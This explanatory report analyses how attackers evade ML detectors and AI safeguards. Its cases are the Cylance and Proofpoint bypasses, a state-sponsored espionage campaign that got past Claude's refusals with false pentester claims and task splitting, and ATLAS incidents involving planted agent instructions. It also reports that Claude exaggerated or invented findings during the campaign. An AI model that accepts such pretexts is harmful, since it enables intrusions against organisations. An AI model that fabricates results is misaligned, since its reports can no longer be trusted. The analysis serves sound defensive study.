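The number of accounts an attacker needs for a search also depends on the defence. The searches by Nasr and colleagues usually succeeded within about 100 queries, which an attacker could spread over a few accounts. AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. A stronger classifier may not stop an automated search, but it can make the search long enough for the developer to notice.

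Each update that breaks the old attack also adds one to M. An attacker who relies on a human expert has to pay the expert again for every version. An attacker who uses an automated search can restart it the same day for a few hundred dollars, but has to send another set of suspicious queries to a developer that has probably seen the last one.

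## What recorded attackers have done

Most evidence about attacks on AI models comes from researchers, who choose an attack because it is new or because it tests a defence. Criminals and spies will use whatever works with the least effort. Records of their attacks are patchy, and some of the most detailed cases involve commercial products that used machine learning to block malware and email scams before chatbots became common.

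### A malware scanner that came with its model

In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), researchers at Skylight Cyber describe how they got malware past an antivirus product from Cylance, part of BlackBerry. The product used a neural network to score each program from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

The researchers needed to know a lot about the model, but anyone with a copy of the product could find it out. Cylance installed the model on its customers' computers, so customers had the weights. The company had encrypted the model and obscured the surrounding code, but the researchers, who said they weren't AI experts, figured out how it scored files with some help from patent filings and public talks. They could then score files on their own machine, without sending Cylance queries that it might flag.

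They found that the model had a strong bias, which let them disguise most malware with the same simple addition. The addition worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on about 340 of a larger set of 384. In earlier work, they had always been able to get a particular program past a particular antivirus product, but each program had required its own expertise and effort.

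BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. However, the researchers had run disguised malware on Cylance-protected machines without it being blocked. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% as reported by the researchers and 50% in Cylance's own tests, and describes the attacker's effort as low in either case. The difference matters little to an attacker who owns the product, because they can test each disguised file privately and send out only those it fails to detect. At 50%, they would need to prepare two files on average for each one that works.

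BlackBerry changed its cloud scoring within three days of the disclosure and began updating customers' software. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the home edition was still vulnerable. CERT/CC expected the fix to stop this disguise and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model. Its notice doesn't mention any criminal using the disguise.

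### An email filter that revealed its scores

Researchers attacked Proofpoint's email filter in the same year without needing the model's weights. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the model and use it to design emails that scored well. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* says researchers at Silent Break Security did this and got malicious emails past the real filter.

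This is the surrogate method that Papernot and colleagues used on image classifiers, but the attacker had a score between about 1 and 999 for each email, which is more informative than the labels alone that Papernot's team received. The filter also scored emails routinely, so an attacker could collect training data without sending anything suspicious.

The scores in Proofpoint's email headers may have been useful to customers, but they also made the filter much easier to copy. Without them, the attacker could have learned only whether each email arrived. Lowd and Meek's spammer had only that information, and their median attack took at least 9,000 queries.

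### Guesses instead of gradients

Researchers carried out both the Cylance and Proofpoint attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages and company data and found that actual attackers rely on guesses that take little effort. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team of academics and industry experts could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack.

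Attackers do try to fool classifiers, though. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reports that a commercial detector's logs contained pages designed to evade it. A phisher can guess that a detector looks for a bank's logo and try altering the logo without knowing anything else about the model.

The same seems to be true of systems that watch a company's network for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider doesn't have such a system's weights and can't query it. The features the system examines also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper calls simple, blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack, because they require no queries or knowledge of the model.

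Guessing can also be cheaper than developing a better attack. Suppose a phishing page costs $1 to put up and one guessed alteration in 50 gets past the detector, so each success costs $50. An attacker who spent $5,000 developing an attack that works half the time would then pay $2 per success, but would need about 100 successes to recover the $5,000. If the company retrains its detector before then, the attacker will have spent more than guessing would have cost.

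An attacker can search systematically without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and repeats. This will probably take more attempts than a search guided by gradients, but for an attacker with a copy of the detector, the extra attempts need only more computing time. The lack of recorded gradient attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector would withstand a determined attacker.

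### What outsiders can reach

How often attackers could use methods from research papers depends on what companies let outsiders do. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the number of queries that published attacks need.

| Queries an outsider can send | Share of respondents | Papers on fooling a model | Papers on copying a model |
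|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Most attacks for fooling a model need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range, though these attacks would also work wherever the limit is higher.

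Making an attack much more efficient exposes relatively few additional models. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 2.7 million queries, too many for nearly every model except the 15.6% with unlimited access. RayS, which had the easier goal of causing any wrong label, took 328 queries. Using over 8,000 times fewer queries would still raise the share of exposed models only to between 24% and 29%.

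Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack, meaning both the model and the ability to send it inputs, while 34.6% gave enough for a black-box attack. For data poisoning, 13 of the 16 papers in the comparison assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their data. An attacker may still have indirect access, because some companies that kept their data closed had collected much of it from public sources, and 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained.

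The survey provides little information about public chatbots. Grosse and colleagues didn't invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and a company that sells access to a chatbot has to let strangers query it. Respondents also described the access their companies intend to allow, which may be less than attackers can get. Cylance presumably didn't intend to let its customers study the model, but they could. In an earlier survey by the same group, some practitioners reported poisoning and attempts to fool their models, so such attacks do happen despite the limited access.

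### Why a possible attack can go unused

An attack may also be possible but not worth the cost. As *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues, an attack on a whole population has to pay for itself on average. Suppose a share d of the population is worth attacking, an attempt on one of these people succeeds with probability p and brings a gain g, and each attempt costs c. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

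d × p × g > c.

As an invented example, suppose one employee in 10,000 has an AI assistant with access to something worth $10,000 to a thief, and a planted instruction works on 1% of these assistants. The expected gain per employee is

0.0001 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $0.01.

If each attempt costs 5 cents, a thief who tries a million employees loses about $40,000. An attempt on one of the right employees would bring in $100 on average, but the thief can't tell who they are, so the attack goes unused.

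Herley shows in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that profitable victims are hard to find. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker can try only 20 people for each profitable victim, they need a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. To learn which signs to look for, the attacker would have to study many profitable victims, which they don't yet have.

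Attackers who gain access must also find a way to profit from it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to turn the money into a form the banks can't take back. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. Someone who extracts a company's files through its AI assistant will also have to find a buyer or demand a ransom.

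This protection can disappear without any change in the defences. If a language model cuts the cost of preparing each attempt from 5 cents to a tenth of a cent, the thief in the example would make $9,000 by attacking a million employees instead of losing $40,000. An attack that nobody used last year may therefore be common next year.

### Attackers who want one victim

The argument is much weaker for an attacker who spends effort on each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* says that such an attacker has to find people of well above average value, and that this value must be visible and concentrated among few people. Wealth is concentrated in this way, since fewer than 2% of Americans are richer than the average. Most people will therefore never face a targeted attack, but the rich can expect a disproportionate number.

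A spy usually knows the victim from the start, so d is 1 and the spy doesn't have to search a population. If a ministry's files are worth $1 million to a foreign government, a 1% chance of getting them justifies spending up to $10,000. The gain may not be financial.

State-sponsored spies can afford sophisticated attacks on AI models, but in the best-documented case they didn't use them. This suggests that cost may not be the main reason ordinary criminals avoid such attacks.

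### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

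The group got past Claude's safeguards by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences. It also had its software divide the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate and didn't reveal the attack's overall purpose to Claude. Anthropic does not report that the group used an automated search for jailbreaks or computed an attack on a surrogate model.

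Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The group's own software mainly connected existing tools, most of which anyone can download. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

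The lie worked long enough for the group to start its campaign. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. Each request had looked harmless on its own, and by the time Anthropic detected the attack from the accounts' overall activity, the group had broken into some of its targets.

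The bans probably cost the group very little. If a $20 account lasts for 1,000 useful requests, losing it adds 2 cents to the cost of each. If every request carried a 10% risk of a ban, that would add $2 per request on average. An attacker who has persuaded the model to cooperate raises few flags at first, so bans cost them far less than they cost someone whose queries keep getting blocked.

### What banned accounts had asked for

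In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a much larger group of attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack rather than an agent to carry it out. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

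The median account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques before it was caught. The analysis classifies what the accounts asked for, not how they got past Claude's refusals, so it can't show how many used a jailbreak and how many just asked for code that looked harmless.

Risk scores from Guru and colleagues suggest that technical skill is becoming less important. They scored each account on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible damage. An attacker's technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the score (correlation 0.28). The espionage group got the highest possible score, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another with little supervision.

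The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this rise. The analysis includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail about, so it can't show what share of all attackers were dangerous.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. One of the report's seven categories is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Companies therefore now have to deal in practice with this way of copying a model, which began as a laboratory attack.

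### Attacks that needed no jailbreak

Other recorded attackers used AI services in ways that a jailbreak wouldn't have helped with. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks involving AI, added 13 consecutive cases between December 2025 and March 2026. Eight were demonstrations by researchers and five were real incidents.

In one of the five, spies used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel for passing commands to a computer they had already broken into. The model didn't have to produce anything harmful. In another, malware that Ukrainian authorities linked to Russia's APT28 group used a language model to generate commands while the malware was running on the victim's computer. A third attacker published a software package under the name of Postmark, an email company, and waited until the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week before changing it to send copies of users'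 emails to the attacker.

The fourth attacker used a badly restricted access token to insert destructive instructions for an AI agent into an official Amazon programming tool. Amazon released the altered version, but a mistake in the attacker's code stopped it from running. Only the fifth case involved an attempt to fool AI systems that look for malware. Someone put instructions for them into a malware prototype, but the instructions didn't work on any model that the security company Check Point tested.

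None of the five depended on computing gradients or on a long search for a jailbreak. In the two most successful attacks on AI software, the attackers got in through an access token and a false name, both familiar problems in ordinary computer security.

### Why the records contain few sophisticated attacks

One possible reason the records contain few sophisticated attacks is that few people are able and willing to carry them out. Outsiders often can't query a model, a long search on a monitored service sets off many flags, and the most effective attacks take months of expert work to develop.

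The obstacles don't seem to be the whole explanation, because sophisticated attacks appear uncommon even where the obstacles are low. Cylance's customers had the model on their own computers, where the company couldn't see or ban anyone who studied it. A disguise that worked on most malware would have been valuable to many criminals, but the only people known to have found one were researchers.

The espionage campaign is also hard to explain this way. A state-sponsored group could presumably have paid for months of work on a jailbreak, but telling Claude a false story was enough. Skylight Cyber's researchers made a similar point about antivirus products, which they could already get past one program at a time. In both cases a simpler method was available, so the lack of sophisticated attacks is weak evidence of how hard they would have been.

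A third possibility is that sophisticated attacks happen but leave no record. Malware that a scanner accepts as harmless doesn't appear in that scanner's list of threats. Someone with a finished jailbreak may need only a few queries, while the espionage group sent thousands. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and there may be nobody monitoring how people use an open-weight model.

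Even a moderate difference in detection rates could make skilled attackers look much rarer than they are. Suppose a company catches half of the crude attackers and one in 20 of the skilled ones. If its records contain 98 crude attackers and two skilled ones, the true numbers are about 196 and 40. Skilled attackers would make up 2% of the records but about 17% of all attackers. No company can make this correction for its real records, because it doesn't know how many attackers it missed.

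Companies' choices about what to publish distort the picture in the other direction. Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. If the company had caught many people using automated jailbreak searches, it would have had good reason to include them, unless it wanted to keep its detection methods secret. Sophisticated attacks are therefore probably rare among those Anthropic detects, though not necessarily among those it misses.

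In ordinary hacking and espionage, attackers seem to forgo real jailbreaks more because simpler methods are available than because of the obstacles to jailbreaking. This may differ for biological weapons, where dedicated classifiers check the content of requests and answers. A false story about the user's purpose should help less against them, so an attacker may have to find a real jailbreak or use an open-weight model. Public records of such attempts are also much sparser than those of cyberattacks.

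The cheapest method of attack can also change. Suppose deceiving a model costs an attacker $50 in time and accounts, and an automated search for a jailbreak costs $5,000. A developer who makes the search ten times as expensive will see no change in the attacks it records, because nobody was paying for a search. If the developer instead trains the model to recognize the deception, some attackers will give up or move to another model, and those who need this particular model will have a reason to start using automated search.
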